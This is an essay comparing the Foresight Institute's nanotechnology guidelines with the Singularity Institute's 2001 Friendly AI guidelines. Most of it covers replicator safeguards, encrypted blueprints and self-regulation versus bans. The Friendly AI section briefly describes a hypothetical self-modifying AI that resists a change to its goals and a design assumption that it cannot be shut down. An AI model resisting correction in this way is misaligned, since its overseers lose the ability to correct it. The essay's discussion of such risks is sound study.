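# The Foresight Nanotechnology Guidelines as a Template for the 2001 Guidelines on Friendly AI

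## Background: two feared technologies and the idea of self-regulation

Molecular nanotechnology (MNT) is the proposed ability to build products of any size with control over the placement of individual molecules. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, used the name Friendly AI for AI that acts to benefit and not harm humans, however capable it becomes. Two American nonprofits wrote safety rules for these technologies before anyone could build them. The Foresight Institute drafted voluntary rules for MNT developers in 1999 and 2000 (the Foresight Guidelines). In 2001 the Singularity Institute published recommendations to AI projects (the SIAI Guidelines), which it hoped would come to serve the same purpose for AI. Neither document had the force of law, so both depended on developers choosing to restrain themselves, as do several pledges that AI companies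 have made since 2023. This similarity alone is not evidence that the companies drew on the older guidelines.

### Molecular nanotechnology and the runaway replicator

The physicist Richard Feynman suggested in 1959 that people might one day build things atom by atom. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer, turned the suggestion into a programme, first in a 1981 technical paper and then in his 1986 popular book, *Engines of Creation*. Living cells already run on molecular machines, and Drexler took this as proof that such machines can work. According to the Foresight Institute's own history, he envisioned engineers redesigning proteins to position reactive groups of atoms precisely, then using the results to build better machines. After several generations, they would arrive at a device that could make almost anything the laws of nature allow, which Drexler called an assembler.

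A manufacturer would have little use for one microscopic assembler but could use a trillion, and the cheap way to get that many is to have assemblers build more assemblers. A machine that can copy itself is called a replicator. If every copy also keeps copying itself, one machine becomes about a billion after thirty rounds.

The idea of self-replicating machines is older than Drexler. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote a 1972 lecture in which the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined self-reproducing machines that could build cities or raise chickens, and warned that unwise use offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster". Drexler added a mechanism at the scale of molecules. In his account, which also appears in that book, a replicator needs materials, energy and instructions. Ordinary chemicals can supply the materials. The instructions are encoded as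 bumps along a long molecule, much like a punched paper tape. A reader turns the bumps into movements of the assembler's arm. The tape describes every part of the system, including itself, so the arm can build a complete copy. The arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human one, and a million movements a second would be slow for it.

The danger is a replicator that can live off whatever it finds outdoors. Drexler warned in 1986 that artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the day could crowd out real ones, and that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People in the field came to call this the gray goo problem. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, prefers "global ecophagy", meaning eating the environment on a planetary scale, and quotes Drexler's conclusion: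 "We cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers." Engineers ordinarily learn by studying failures and trying again, but a runaway replicator might leave nobody alive to do so.

Many scientists thought the assembler itself was science fiction. Khushf (2004), in *The Ethics of Nanotechnology*, reports that Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, accused Drexler of being "in a pretend world" where atoms go wherever a computer program directs them. Khushf also reports that only one company, Zyvex, had the stated goal of creating assemblers.

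Those who did believe in assemblers gradually lost much of their fear of accidents. A free-living replicator would have to be tiny yet contain the means to travel, a protective shell, a full set of blueprints with a computer to read them, a chemistry able to digest random matter, and the machinery to build with it. A factory needs few of these. Drexler's picture of the technology moved from swarms of assemblers to a desktop machine about the size of a microwave oven, which would run on pure industrial chemicals. In the 2009 talk *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing*, Lewis dates the first doubts about accidental runaway to as early as 1988. By 2004 Drexler and his co-author Chris Phoenix thought weapons a greater problem than runaway copying, though they still wanted to prohibit building anything like a dangerous replicator. According to *Nanotechnology* (1995), an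 online note that its author revised in July 2026, molecular technology exists and keeps improving, but it is wet and chemical rather than made of the rigid machines Drexler imagined.

Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, the year *Engines of Creation* came out, to pursue the benefits described in the book and prevent the harms. The institute began holding research conferences in 1989 and gives prizes for progress toward building with atomic precision. Khushf counts it among the groups that celebrate molecular manufacturing and try to calm critics by showing how people could develop it responsibly. The Foresight Guidelines therefore came from people who wanted the technology to be developed and who had both expertise and a stake in how strict the rules would be.

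### Seed AI, hard takeoff and Friendly AI

Yudkowsky had a similar worry about seed AI, a program built to improve its own design. A program that can understand and rewrite its own code can make itself a somewhat better programmer, then find improvements that the earlier version missed, and the cycle repeats. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) adds that such an AI could take on more hardware, and that transistors run much faster than neurons. A hard takeoff is a very fast rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky put its length at "weeks or hours", compared with months or years for a slow takeoff.

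Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff the most likely course, but he also thought AI designers should plan for one whether or not it was likely. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue should, to be safe, assume half the expected traffic, while the engineer designing the bridge should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to be cautious like the engineer and assume that nobody could shut the AI down, that it would alter its own architecture without human help, and that it would have its own nanotechnology. The last assumption connects the two feared technologies, because the first AI to pass through a takeoff would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world".

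His answer was Friendly AI. The term refers to how an AI behaves, regardless of its internal workings. He ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI is unintelligent or misinformed, since the AI would outgrow it, and he did not want a long list of prohibitions. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), the Singularity Institute's short introduction to the subject, illustrates the difficulty with an AI in a car factory whose ultimate goal is to paint cars green. If the factory switches to red, and the AI can modify itself and foresee the results, it will resist the change without any malice, because a future self that paints cars red will paint fewer of them green. The proposed remedy was to have the AI treat its goals as probable and open to correction, as its best understanding so far of what the programmers meant. It would then treat a correction as new information about the goal.

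The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began in 2000 as a nonprofit for building and promoting Friendly AI. Like Foresight, it hoped to bring about the technology it was writing rules for. Yudkowsky's book-length *Creating Friendly AI* (CFAI), released on 15 June 2001, gives the theory behind the SIAI Guidelines.

### Law, relinquishment and self-regulation

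Someone who took either danger seriously in 2000 could ask for law, relinquishment or self-regulation. Under law, a government sets conditions for the work and punishes those who break them. Freitas expected governments to regulate nanotechnology in grades, as they already regulate drugs, with light rules for over-the-counter products, heavy ones for prescription medicines and a ban on some narcotics. In 2000 he had called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with replicators that forage for their own materials. James Hughes, of Trinity College, argued in 2001 that the only safe and feasible course was to build institutions able to monitor, regulate and respond to such threats.

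Bill Joy, a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, called for relinquishment, a decision by humanity not to develop certain dangerous technologies at all. His essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in the April issue of *Wired*, begins with self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a robot, an engineered organism or a nanomachine can multiply. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but the new technologies would require little beyond knowledge, which anyone can copy. A small group or a single person might therefore do harm on a scale that once took a state. Moreover, companies were doing most of the work, under competitive pressure and with no profit in publicising the dangers.

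Joy then considered possible solutions. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy answered that nothing could stop it from attacking the biosphere itself, as in an autoimmune disease. Emigration into space would leave most people behind. Legal liability would not work either. In a footnote, Joy cited David Forrest, who pointed out that no developer could bear the cost of a destroyed biosphere, so strict liability (payment for damage regardless of fault) would in theory rule out the whole activity. That left government regulation, which Joy found "not a comforting thought".

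Joy proposed limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons, based on the recognition that such weapons are hard to create but easy to duplicate. International conventions against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Although Joy was uncomfortable with regulation, his proposal would need a great deal of it. He conceded that verification would be harder this time because commercial and military uses are difficult to separate, and he asked for inspection on an unprecedented scale and an ethical code for scientists like the Hippocratic oath.

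Freitas objected that a ban would fail and do harm, because responsible groups would stop work on defences while others carried on in secret. He quotes the lawyer Glenn Reynolds, a participant in Foresight's guidelines workshop, who says that German missiles fell on London because a British act of 1875 had barred private experiments with explosives and rockets. Reynolds overstates the act's effect, since much else separated British from German rocketry by the 1940s. Freitas's argument about defences does not need this example, but it assumes that defences are feasible, which Joy denied. Yudkowsky also rejected relinquishment, for his own reasons.

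Self-regulation means that developers adopt rules and apply them to themselves without being legally required to. Like law, it lets work go ahead under conditions, but it differs in who writes the conditions and what a developer risks by ignoring them. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* asked researchers and industry to adopt controls that fit current knowledge before someone else imposed "reflexive, or poorly informed controls" on them. The *Guidelines* left open whether more controls would prove necessary, and suggested that this might depend on how well the voluntary ones worked.

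They looked to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines on recombinant DNA as a precedent. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from very different organisms, splice it together and multiply the result in bacteria. Some feared they might create hazards such as gut bacteria that carried the genes of a cancer virus. Lewis recounts that a committee of prominent scientists proposed that their colleagues postpone certain experiments, and that researchers met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to settle how to resume. They matched the strictness of containment to the suspected hazard, using physical means (special laboratories, procedures and training) and biological means (bacteria unable to survive outside the laboratory). The NIH issued its guidelines in 1976.

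The nanotechnologists counted this as self-regulation because scientists had raised the alarm, paused the work and devised the precautions themselves. Lewis credits the Asilomar meeting with helping to convince Congress that no further restrictions were necessary. Foresight's drafters were struck that privately funded researchers kept submitting their experiments for review voluntarily. But laboratories that took federal funds had to follow the guidelines, and the government could withhold the money if they didn't. The NIH relaxed the rules as experience accumulated, and Lewis knew of no documented hazard to public health from recombinant DNA in the 34 years after Asilomar. He took this as a sign that the technique had posed little risk, which makes recombinant DNA a poor test of how well scientists restrain themselves when the risk is large. Freitas and Merkle, who both helped to draft the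 Foresight Guidelines, called their principles only "crudely analogous" to the NIH's.

Recombinant DNA was also a working technique when its users met at Asilomar. When the two institutes wrote their guidelines, nobody had built a replicator by molecular nanotechnology or a seed AI. Jacobstein, who helped revise the Foresight Guidelines, said in his talk *Nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing* that the technology "has not quite happened yet". In *What is Friendly AI?* the Singularity Institute described every existing AI as a tool that made no independent decisions able to harm or benefit humans, though it believed true AI could come within ten years and admitted this was not a cautious estimate. Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years. In 2009 Lewis still placed replicating molecular systems decades away. The biologists at Asilomar had little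 hard data on risk, but they could learn from the bacteria and DNA in their laboratories, whereas the people who drafted rules between 1999 and 2001 had only designs and arguments, many of which they had produced themselves.

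## The Foresight Guidelines: how they were drafted and what they asked

### From Monterey to version 3.7

People around the Foresight Institute had discussed safety rules for molecular nanotechnology (MNT) for more than a decade before a group of them met to write some. Drexler described possible safeguards in *Engines of Creation*. According to Freitas and Merkle, David Forrest suggested that interested parties could agree on safe designs and test methods and turn them into standards. Joy later cited Forrest's argument about liability.

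The group met in Monterey, California, over the weekend of 19–21 February 1999. Foresight sponsored the meeting with the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing (IMM), a nonprofit that had done research toward MNT since 1991. The Foresight Institute names twelve participants: its founders, Drexler and Peterson; IMM's chairman, Neil Jacobstein; Ralph Merkle, who worked with both organisations; Tanya Jones; Mark Miller; James Bennett; Pat Parker; Greg Burch; Ed Niehaus; Philippe Van Nedervelde; and Glenn Reynolds. Reynolds (2003) wrote in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* that the group came from science, defence, environmental work and law.

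The participants agreed to review the draft among themselves, discuss it at Foresight's meetings during 1999 and then put it on the web. They hoped that organisations funding MNT research would endorse and adopt it. Jacobstein led discussions of it in May and November. The Foresight Institute's *Program 1999 Fall Foresight Weekend* (1999) refers to it as the "Draft Foresight Guidelines" and includes a request for members' thoughts on how to refine and spread it. Merkle attached the draft to his testimony before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 1999. Smalley, the chemist who dismissed Drexler's assemblers, testified at the same hearing.

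The participants were still debating whether the text was ready for wide release when *Wired* published Joy's essay in its April 2000 issue, according to the Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), the programme of a members' meeting that May. Freitas then critiqued the draft, and Merkle and Jacobstein revised it. The order of events suggests, but does not prove, that Joy's essay hastened publication.

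Joy came to the May meeting by invitation and joined a session that Jacobstein led on version 3.6. Although he had just called for relinquishment, he offered several suggestions to people who meant to go ahead. One was to require developers to carry insurance. The Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy suggests insurance as risk reduction mechanism for nanotechnology* quotes a later essay in which he argued that society could "price catastrophe into the cost of doing business" instead of regulating. Actuaries would estimate the danger of each activity, and the most dangerous would cost the most to insure. Insurers that must pay for accidents also have a reason to inspect their customers, so compulsory insurance would put every developer under private oversight.

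The published rule is much milder. It suggests insurance discounts for developers who certify their compliance with the Guidelines, but a discount matters only to a developer who would buy insurance anyway. The drafters mentioned insurance requirements only in a list of ways to enforce future versions. Even a strict requirement would not have covered the worst case, because no insurer could pay for a destroyed biosphere.

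Jacobstein worked the comments from this and later discussions into version 3.7. Foresight announced it as the first public version on 14 June 2000, in *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), though Merkle had given Congress a draft a year earlier. Readers could attach comments to the text with a web program called Crit. Zyvex endorsed the Guidelines at once, but Merkle was by then on its staff, so the company had helped to write them. Jacobstein was scheduled to speak about the Guidelines in September at the Foresight Institute's *2000 Fall Foresight Gathering* (2000). Yudkowsky was scheduled to speak later the same day, for the new Singularity Institute, on how to bring about machine intelligence sooner.

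### The general principles

Version 3.7 has a long preamble followed by three sets of rules: eight principles for the field, seven "development principles" for replicating systems and the people who build them, and six design guidelines for devices. Reynolds thought the document was "more like guidelines for formulating regulations" than a set of regulations.

Much of the top layer concerns access. The drafters distinguished the products of MNT from the technology for making them. Anyone should be able to have a finished product, such as a strong, light building material, unless it poses a risk to global security. Under a development principle, the ability to develop molecular manufacturing should go, whenever possible, only to responsible actors who have agreed to use the Guidelines. The distinction makes sense because a general-purpose manufacturing system, unlike a building material, might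 be able to make another like itself.

The Foresight Guidelines also proposed incentives for compliance. They recommended that willingness to self-regulate be one condition for access to advanced forms of the technology. Governments, companies and individuals who refused to follow responsible principles should, if possible, be at a disadvantage in obtaining intellectual property, technology and markets. These incentives would work only while those who complied held something the others needed, because a developer who could build everything alone would lose little by refusing.

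Several principles deal with law. Accidental or wilful misuse of MNT must be subject to legal liability and, where appropriate, criminal prosecution. Regulators should have clear mandates and fair, efficient methods for classifying hazards, carrying out inspections and enforcing the rules, but the drafters saw great value in limiting the law to the minimum needed for safety. They wanted nations and non-governmental organisations to find ways of restricting misuse without hampering peaceful or defensive work, but as a group they did not endorse any particular treaty.

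Another principle is that people in the field should develop and use professional guidelines based on reliable technology and knowledge of the environmental, security, ethical and economic issues. A further principle covers ecology and public health because, according to the preamble, products made of diamond-like material might not break down easily and consumers might at first have no way to recycle them. The remaining principle is a list of built-in safety mechanisms, which also appears word for word among the design guidelines.

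### How the technical safeguards would work

The most important technical rule is that artificial replicators must not be capable of replication "in a natural, uncontrolled environment". It would forbid the omnivorous artificial bacteria that Drexler had warned about, whatever their purpose. The rule does not specify how to prevent such replication. Freitas and Merkle explain that two of the main methods make the replicator depend on a vital resource, either material or information, from which the builder can physically separate it.

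A "vitamin" is the material kind of dependence. The human body needs vitamins that it cannot make, and a replicator could likewise need a chemical or part that it cannot make and that does not exist in nature. The supply then limits the population, so if every copy needs one such part, a thousand parts allow at most a thousand copies, however fast the machines could otherwise multiply. Dependence on a single artificial fuel limits the population through energy instead. A replicator without its vitamin may keep running but cannot multiply, whereas one without fuel stops altogether. The Foresight Guidelines specified "absolute" dependence because a replicator that could burn a second fuel might find it outdoors.

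Reynolds compared this approach to the biological containment of recombinant DNA. In *To evolve or not to evolve*, Ellery and Eiben describe several layers of protection for a self-replicating machine for the Moon. The first is a related restriction, which centralises mass manufacturing so that the machines cannot replicate themselves.

Drexler's 1986 assembler carried a complete tape of its own design. With broadcast instructions, the plans instead stay in a central computer, and the small machines that do the building, called constructors, hold none of them. The computer sends all the constructors the same simple commands, perhaps as pressure waves. A typical command in Freitas and Merkle is to move the constructor's arm one nanometre to the left.

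Living cells work in a similar way. The nucleus sends instructions in messenger molecules to as many as ten million ribosomes, which follow them to assemble proteins. Freitas and Merkle report that when experimenters blocked one kind of message, production of the corresponding protein fell by 98 per cent. A constructor that drifted out of range of its transmitter would also stop building, because it would no longer receive instructions. The design has commercial advantages too, since constructors without onboard plans are smaller and simpler, and their operator can quickly switch them to a new product. Its weak point is the transmitter, because anyone who seized it would control all the constructors.

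The drafters also wanted control signals to run through the whole device, so that no subassembly could work independently. A broken-off arm, for example, would be useless. A later version of the Guidelines applies the same idea to a whole factory. A machine removed from the line would be inert, and the Foresight Institute compares it to a light bulb pulled from its socket.

A termination date is a timer that shuts the device down. Reynolds also mentions a limit on the number of generations. Unlike a vitamin or a broadcast, a timer needs nothing from outside, so it could still stop a device that had escaped and found everything it needed to operate. But if the timer breaks, the device keeps going. In his January 2000 talk, Jacobstein described a safer arrangement, in which the device switches itself off unless something keeps it on. Freitas and Merkle found a working example in the rules of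 BattleBots, a televised contest between armed robots, which required each robot to cut its motor and weapon power within one second of losing its remote-control signal. Version 3.7 does not list automatic switch-off separately, though a device that needs a broadcast to operate behaves in much the same way. Freitas and Merkle also describe "terminator" genes, which researchers built into crops to stop them spreading to neighbouring fields, with only limited success.

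Audit trails are records that replicating systems would generate as they worked. They would not stop a replicator, but they serve the development principle that designs should limit proliferation and make replicating systems traceable. The Foresight Guidelines do not specify what a record should contain. To trace a stray machine, an investigator would need to know at least which machine built it, when, and with which version of the instructions.

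All these safeguards could fail if replicators changed from one generation to the next. If one copy in a trillion no longer needed the vitamin, it could multiply outdoors and pass that ability to its descendants. Freitas and Merkle list three conditions for evolution: things multiply, offspring resemble their parents, and the resemblance is imperfect. A manufacturer wants the first two, so safety depends on preventing the third. Version 3.7 therefore calls for all replicated information to be free of errors. It discourages evolution within self-replicating manufacturing systems, and mutation outside sealed laboratories. Merkle had advised in 1989 against letting replicators exchange genetic instructions, as even bacteria do, because such exchange is a major reason living things can evolve.

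No machine can copy information without ever making an error, because radiation and heat always corrupt some of it, as Schneider (1991) told an online nanotechnology discussion group in *Re: Hardware Error Checking*. He was answering a reader who recalled that Merkle had suggested encrypting a replicator's "genes". The attribution is plausible, since Merkle co-invented public-key cryptography. Schneider called the idea elegant and supported it with Claude Shannon's theorem that suitable coding can make errors as rare as one likes. But he was treating encryption and error-correcting codes as the same thing. An error-correcting code adds extra bits so that a machine can repair damaged information, which makes lasting errors rarer. Encryption doesn't prevent errors, but it can stop the remaining ones from producing a new working design.

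### The encrypted blueprint: a worked example

Under the encryption rule, any self-replicating device that carries enough information to describe its own manufacture should encrypt that information so that any copying error will "randomize its blueprint". The rule doesn't apply to a constructor that depends entirely on broadcasts, because it carries no such blueprint.

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A blueprint consists of 1,000 measurements, each an eight-bit number from 0 to 255. One sets an arm's length at 100 atoms, or 01100100 in binary. A parent machine builds an offspring correctly but makes one mistake in the offspring's copy of the blueprint.

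If the blueprint is plain and the mistake falls on the last bit of that measurement, it becomes 01100101, or 101. The other 999 measurements are unchanged. When the offspring builds its own machines, their arms are one atom longer. They probably still work, and they pass the new length on. If the longer arm lets them copy themselves a little faster, they will slowly outnumber the rest. The next mistake will then start from the altered design, and evolution proceeds by small, working, inherited changes like these.

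Now suppose the machines store the blueprint in encrypted form and decrypt it with a key whenever they build. The parent again gets one of the 8,000 stored bits wrong. If the cipher is one in which changing any single stored bit gives every bit of the decrypted text an even chance of changing, each measurement comes out as a random number between 0 and 255.

| | Plain blueprint | Encrypted blueprint |
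|---|---|---|
| Wrong bits in storage | 1 of 8,000 | 1 of 8,000 |
| Wrong bits when the machine reads it | 1 | about 4,000 |
| Wrong measurements | 1 of 1,000 | about 996 of 1,000 |
| What the offspring can build | a machine with a slightly longer arm | nothing that works |

The chance that the other 999 measurements all survive is (1/256)^999, which is less than 1 in 10^2,400. The offspring works because its parent built it from good instructions, but it will have no working descendants.

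The example assumes that the cipher has an avalanche effect, meaning that a small change in the input unpredictably alters about half the bits of the output. It also assumes that this effect extends across the whole blueprint during decryption. The designer of a replicator would want an error to do as much damage as possible, but for communications engineers the effect is a nuisance, since a little noise on the line can ruin a long stretch of the message. *Statistical Characterization of Decryption Errors in Block-Ciphered Systems* (2015) measures this damage.

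Encryption alone does not guarantee that an error will randomise the blueprint. The standard cipher, AES, works on blocks of 128 bits, and engineers can apply it to longer texts using several methods, called modes. In slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Mouha (2023) compared how one flipped bit affects decryption in each mode. In counter mode, it flips only the corresponding bit of the decrypted text, so the encrypted blueprint in the example would still produce the 101-atom arm, as the plain one did. In ECB mode, it scrambles a single block, which would turn sixteen of the measurements into nonsense and leave 984 intact. This would usually ruin the machine, but if those sixteen measurements described the termination timer, the result might be a working replicator without one. Only the strongest option in Mouha's comparison scrambles everything.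 The Foresight drafters avoided this problem by specifying that an error must randomise the blueprint, rather than asking only for encryption.

A checksum is a simpler safeguard. Before building, the machine calculates a number from its blueprint and compares it with a stored value. If the two differ, it stops, marks itself for disposal or destroys itself, as Freitas and Merkle describe. But if a fault disables the comparison, a machine with an unencrypted blueprint will build the altered design, whereas a machine that fails to decrypt its blueprint has only meaningless instructions to follow.

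Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, counted the encryption rule among Foresight's "sensible proposals" and noted a second benefit. If a machine assembles an offspring badly, the offspring still receives a copy of the original instructions, so its own offspring should come out right. He also noted that the rule would not stop a defect that passes down the generations without changing the blueprint, as a prion, a misfolded protein, spreads by misfolding others. For example, a robot arm might omit one carbon atom from every arm it builds, and each of those arms might then do the same. Chris Phoenix, Drexler's later co-author, had raised the same possibility.

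Yudkowsky did not think this could lead to much evolution. In his example, a normal machine copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and a defective one, which needs one atom fewer, every 999.99999 seconds. The defective line would gain one extra doubling after 100 million rounds of copying, or about 3,000 years. But unchecked doubling would use up the atoms in the visible universe in fewer than 300 rounds.

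The arithmetic shows that replicators would be unlikely to evolve complex new abilities, but they could lose a safeguard more easily, because one change can be enough. A reader replying to Yudkowsky imagined machines that copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them, and a single mutation that leaves one machine's offspring without a working circuit. Encrypting the whole blueprint would guard against this, because an error that removed the circuit from the plans would also ruin the rest of them. Encryption would not help if a damaged arm kept building both damaged arms and faulty circuits, so designers would have to look for such defects in the machinery itself.

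Another design guideline recommends encrypted instruction sets to discourage piracy and irresponsible proliferation. Freitas and Merkle report that the physicist Freeman Dyson found this the most interesting idea in the document and wondered whether living cells had evolved some form of encryption to keep viruses from hijacking them. Encryption protects less well against theft than against accidents, because a machine that builds from an encrypted blueprint needs access to the key, and someone who captures a machine with the key on board may be able to extract it. Reynolds judged that built-in protections would probably be effective against accidents but only helpful against abuse, which he considered the real problem.

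### Which rules an inspector could check

Version 3.7 did not appoint an inspector or prescribe any tests. The next table pairs its technical and organisational rules with checks that an inspector might have made if there had been replicators to inspect.

| Rule | Possible check |
|---|---|
| No replication in a natural environment | Try the replicator in sealed samples of soil, water and air |
| Artificial fuel or vitamin | Withhold it and see whether copying stops |
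| Broadcast instructions | Switch off the transmitter |
| Control signals routed through the whole device | Remove a subassembly and try to operate it |
| Termination date | Set the clock forward |
| Encrypted blueprint | Flip one stored bit, decrypt, and count the changes |
| Audit trail | Compare the records with the machines present |
| Error-free replicated information | Measure the error rate, once someone has set a limit |
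| Distribution only to responsible actors who accept the Guidelines | Ask for the recipient's agreement; "responsible" has no definition |
| Systematic security for designs and capabilities | Review the measures, once someone has set a standard |
| Evolution and mutation "discouraged" | None |
| "Attempt to consider" environmental consequences | None, beyond asking for signs of effort |
| Self-regulation "whenever possible" | None |

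The first rule in the table is the hardest to verify of those an inspector could test. A replicator that fails to copy itself in a hundred soil samples might succeed in the next. An inspector would learn more by checking the design to confirm that the replicator needs something nature does not supply.

The wording also gives developers considerable freedom over features that are easy to test. Of the 21 rules in the three layers, only two contain the word "must": the ban on replication in a natural environment and the principle that legal liability must constrain misuse. Nearly all the others use "should". The guidelines introduce the fuel, the broadcasts, the signal routing and the termination date with "such as", so none of them is compulsory. An inspector could find that a device had no termination date but could not fail it for that reason, because its builder might have chosen another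 mechanism.

The drafters had some reason to be lenient about evolution. Engineers can use it to develop systems that are too complex to design by hand, by letting variants compete and keeping the best. Merkle's 1989 advice against exchanging genetic instructions allowed for legitimate research under tight constraints. The drafters could have written those constraints into the rule, but they said only that evolution "is discouraged", which left open who would discourage it and what would happen to a developer who went ahead.

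The drafters did not know enough to write a stricter environmental rule. Jacobstein told his Stanford audience that people still had a poor understanding of how living things interact with one another and with their surroundings, and that the thousands of synthetic compounds released in the previous century had often done unplanned damage. The drafters asked developers to attempt to consider environmental consequences systematically and to limit them to the intended ones. They noted that this would take significant research on environmental models and risk management. Without that research, an inspector would have had no standard for judging whether an attempt was good enough.

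The drafters expected the Guidelines to become specific enough over time to support a legally enforceable framework. They had also left engineering questions open. In the abstract of a later conference talk, *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein proposed to examine the technical strengths and weaknesses of the safeguards, and whether the Guidelines were justified in assuming that self-replicating assemblers were feasible at all.

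## What self-regulation of nanotechnology was expected to achieve, and what came of it

The drafters could leave so much unfinished because they expected the Guidelines to be useful long before anyone enforced them. They hoped that voluntary rules would prevent bad laws, keep research in the open and shape the profession's habits. They expected insurers, suppliers and customers to reward developers who complied, and thought legislators could eventually base a law on the rules. These hopes rested on assumptions about how developers and governments behave, some of which conflicted.

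### Heading off hasty laws

Reynolds, the law professor who took part in the Monterey workshop, made the legal case for the Guidelines in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*. Congress, he wrote, tends to "discover" a technology through excited press coverage and then to legislate quickly and unwisely. He cited a 1995 *Time* cover story about internet pornography. Many people credit the story with prompting the Communications Decency Act, though critics later discredited the study it drew on. Reynolds thought the Guidelines could work as an inoculation, because legislators who took a sudden interest in nanotechnology would find that people had already thought carefully about how to regulate it.

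Strict laws can also defeat their own purpose, and Reynolds took three examples from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. American law on workplace poisons was so demanding that the responsible agency had controlled only ten of the many suspected substances. Emission limits on new cars made them more expensive, so people kept their older, more polluting ones for longer. A duty to use the best available technology discourages companies from inventing anything better, since they would then have to adopt it. These examples are arguments against clumsy laws, but they do not show that developers do better with no law at all, and Reynolds did not claim that they do. He wanted self-regulation together with government coordination and monitoring.

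Reynolds also described a drawback of successful self-regulation. Biotechnology companies regulated themselves so smoothly that Americans hardly discussed genetically modified crops until the late 1990s, when farmers were already growing them. Opponents took advantage of the lack of discussion. The chemist Vicki Colvin told Congress in 2003 that the industry had gone from "wow" to "yuck" to "bankrupt". Reynolds did not expect this to happen to nanotechnology, because people were already arguing about it publicly.

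The hasty law never came, but there is little reason to credit the Guidelines, because legislators were more eager to fund nanotechnology than to restrict it. In November 2003 Congress sent President Bush a bill authorising nearly $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research.

### The ban that is 99.99 per cent effective

The drafters opposed prohibition mainly because a few people would ignore it. They conceded that a perfect ban could in theory avoid the risks of MNT. But according to the Foresight Institute, a 99.99 per cent effective ban would leave development to "the 0.01% that evaded and ignored the ban". Reynolds raised the figure to 99.999 per cent and imagined the evaders as rogue states, which would then have a monopoly on a powerful technology.

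Reynolds also thought a perfect ban was impossible. A ban on assemblers alone would leave most of the research legal, and someone could complete the last steps in secret. A broader ban would cover chip manufacturing and much of biotechnology. Inspectors would have trouble finding offenders in either case, because the main tools were computers and scanning microscopes, which some laboratories built for themselves. Nuclear weapons programmes, by contrast, need large, conspicuous plants. He accepted that nanotechnology would develop recognisable equipment as it matured, but he thought that would be too late for a credible ban.

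Voluntary rules would not reach everyone either, so the same argument may count against them. The two policies differ in the risk from laboratories that comply, as some invented numbers help to show. Suppose 10,000 laboratories can build replicators, and each careless laboratory has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting a disastrous replicator escape. Without any rules, disaster is almost certain. If 9,999 laboratories obey a ban, the one that evades it leaves a risk of 1 per cent. The risk is also 1 per cent if those 9,999 instead build replicators under voluntary rules with perfect safeguards. But if each compliant laboratory still has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an escape, the total risk rises to about 10 per cent, most of it from laboratories that follow the rules.

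Voluntary rules therefore prevent accidents no better than a ban that the same number of people obey, and they may do worse. The argument for them has to rest on two other claims. The first is that more developers will obey mild rules than strict ones. The drafters believed this, and warned that people would ignore guidelines that seemed too restrictive. The second, which Freitas made and Joy denied, is that responsible developers can build defences.

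The argument also assumes that the evaders could succeed alone. A ban that stopped nearly everyone else would deprive them of suppliers, trained colleagues and published results, and so might delay them for a long time. In the 2004 version of the Guidelines, the Foresight Institute wrote that an imperfect ban "could" result in development by the evaders, where it had earlier written "would".

### Keeping research in the open

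The drafters worried that strict rules would drive research underground, even in countries that meant to obey them. They told future revisers of the Guidelines to avoid this, since countries that complied could fall behind technically, economically and militarily. When the Guidelines came out, Merkle argued that development under public oversight in democratic countries was safest, partly because it would "pre-empt secret development by undemocratic regimes", according to the Foresight Institute. David Jeremiah, an American admiral, had told a 1995 Foresight conference that he pictured "five smart guys from Somalia" turning the world upside down. He feared that uninformed policymakers would hold back commercial work and give people outside the rules a permanent lead.

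Governments can also impose secrecy. Reynolds considered the option of leaving nanotechnology to the military and warned against it with a story from the early nuclear age. A small company with no government contracts tried to patent an invention and learned that it included a highly classified idea. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the company's staff could not keep using the invention until officials had investigated and cleared them. Reynolds also expected secret military work to be less safe than civilian work, because fewer people would be looking for faults.

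Mild rules may keep honest developers from hiding their work, but they don't help find developers who already have reasons to hide. Openness also makes it harder to control knowledge. The Guidelines asked developers to secure their designs against unplanned distribution, which is hard to combine with wide outside scrutiny. Reynolds thought that publishing designs openly might make systems more robust, but admitted that this could conflict with other controls.

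### Professional norms

Reynolds called the rules that biologists adopted for recombinant DNA "soft law", meaning that they relied more on professional culture and expectations than on harsh regulation. If most people in a field share good values, they can notice and respond to misconduct that officials would miss. People who feel morally bound by a rule are likely to follow it even where the law cannot be enforced, and newcomers pick up the attitude from their colleagues. He observed that such norms are why people wash their hair and mow their lawns.

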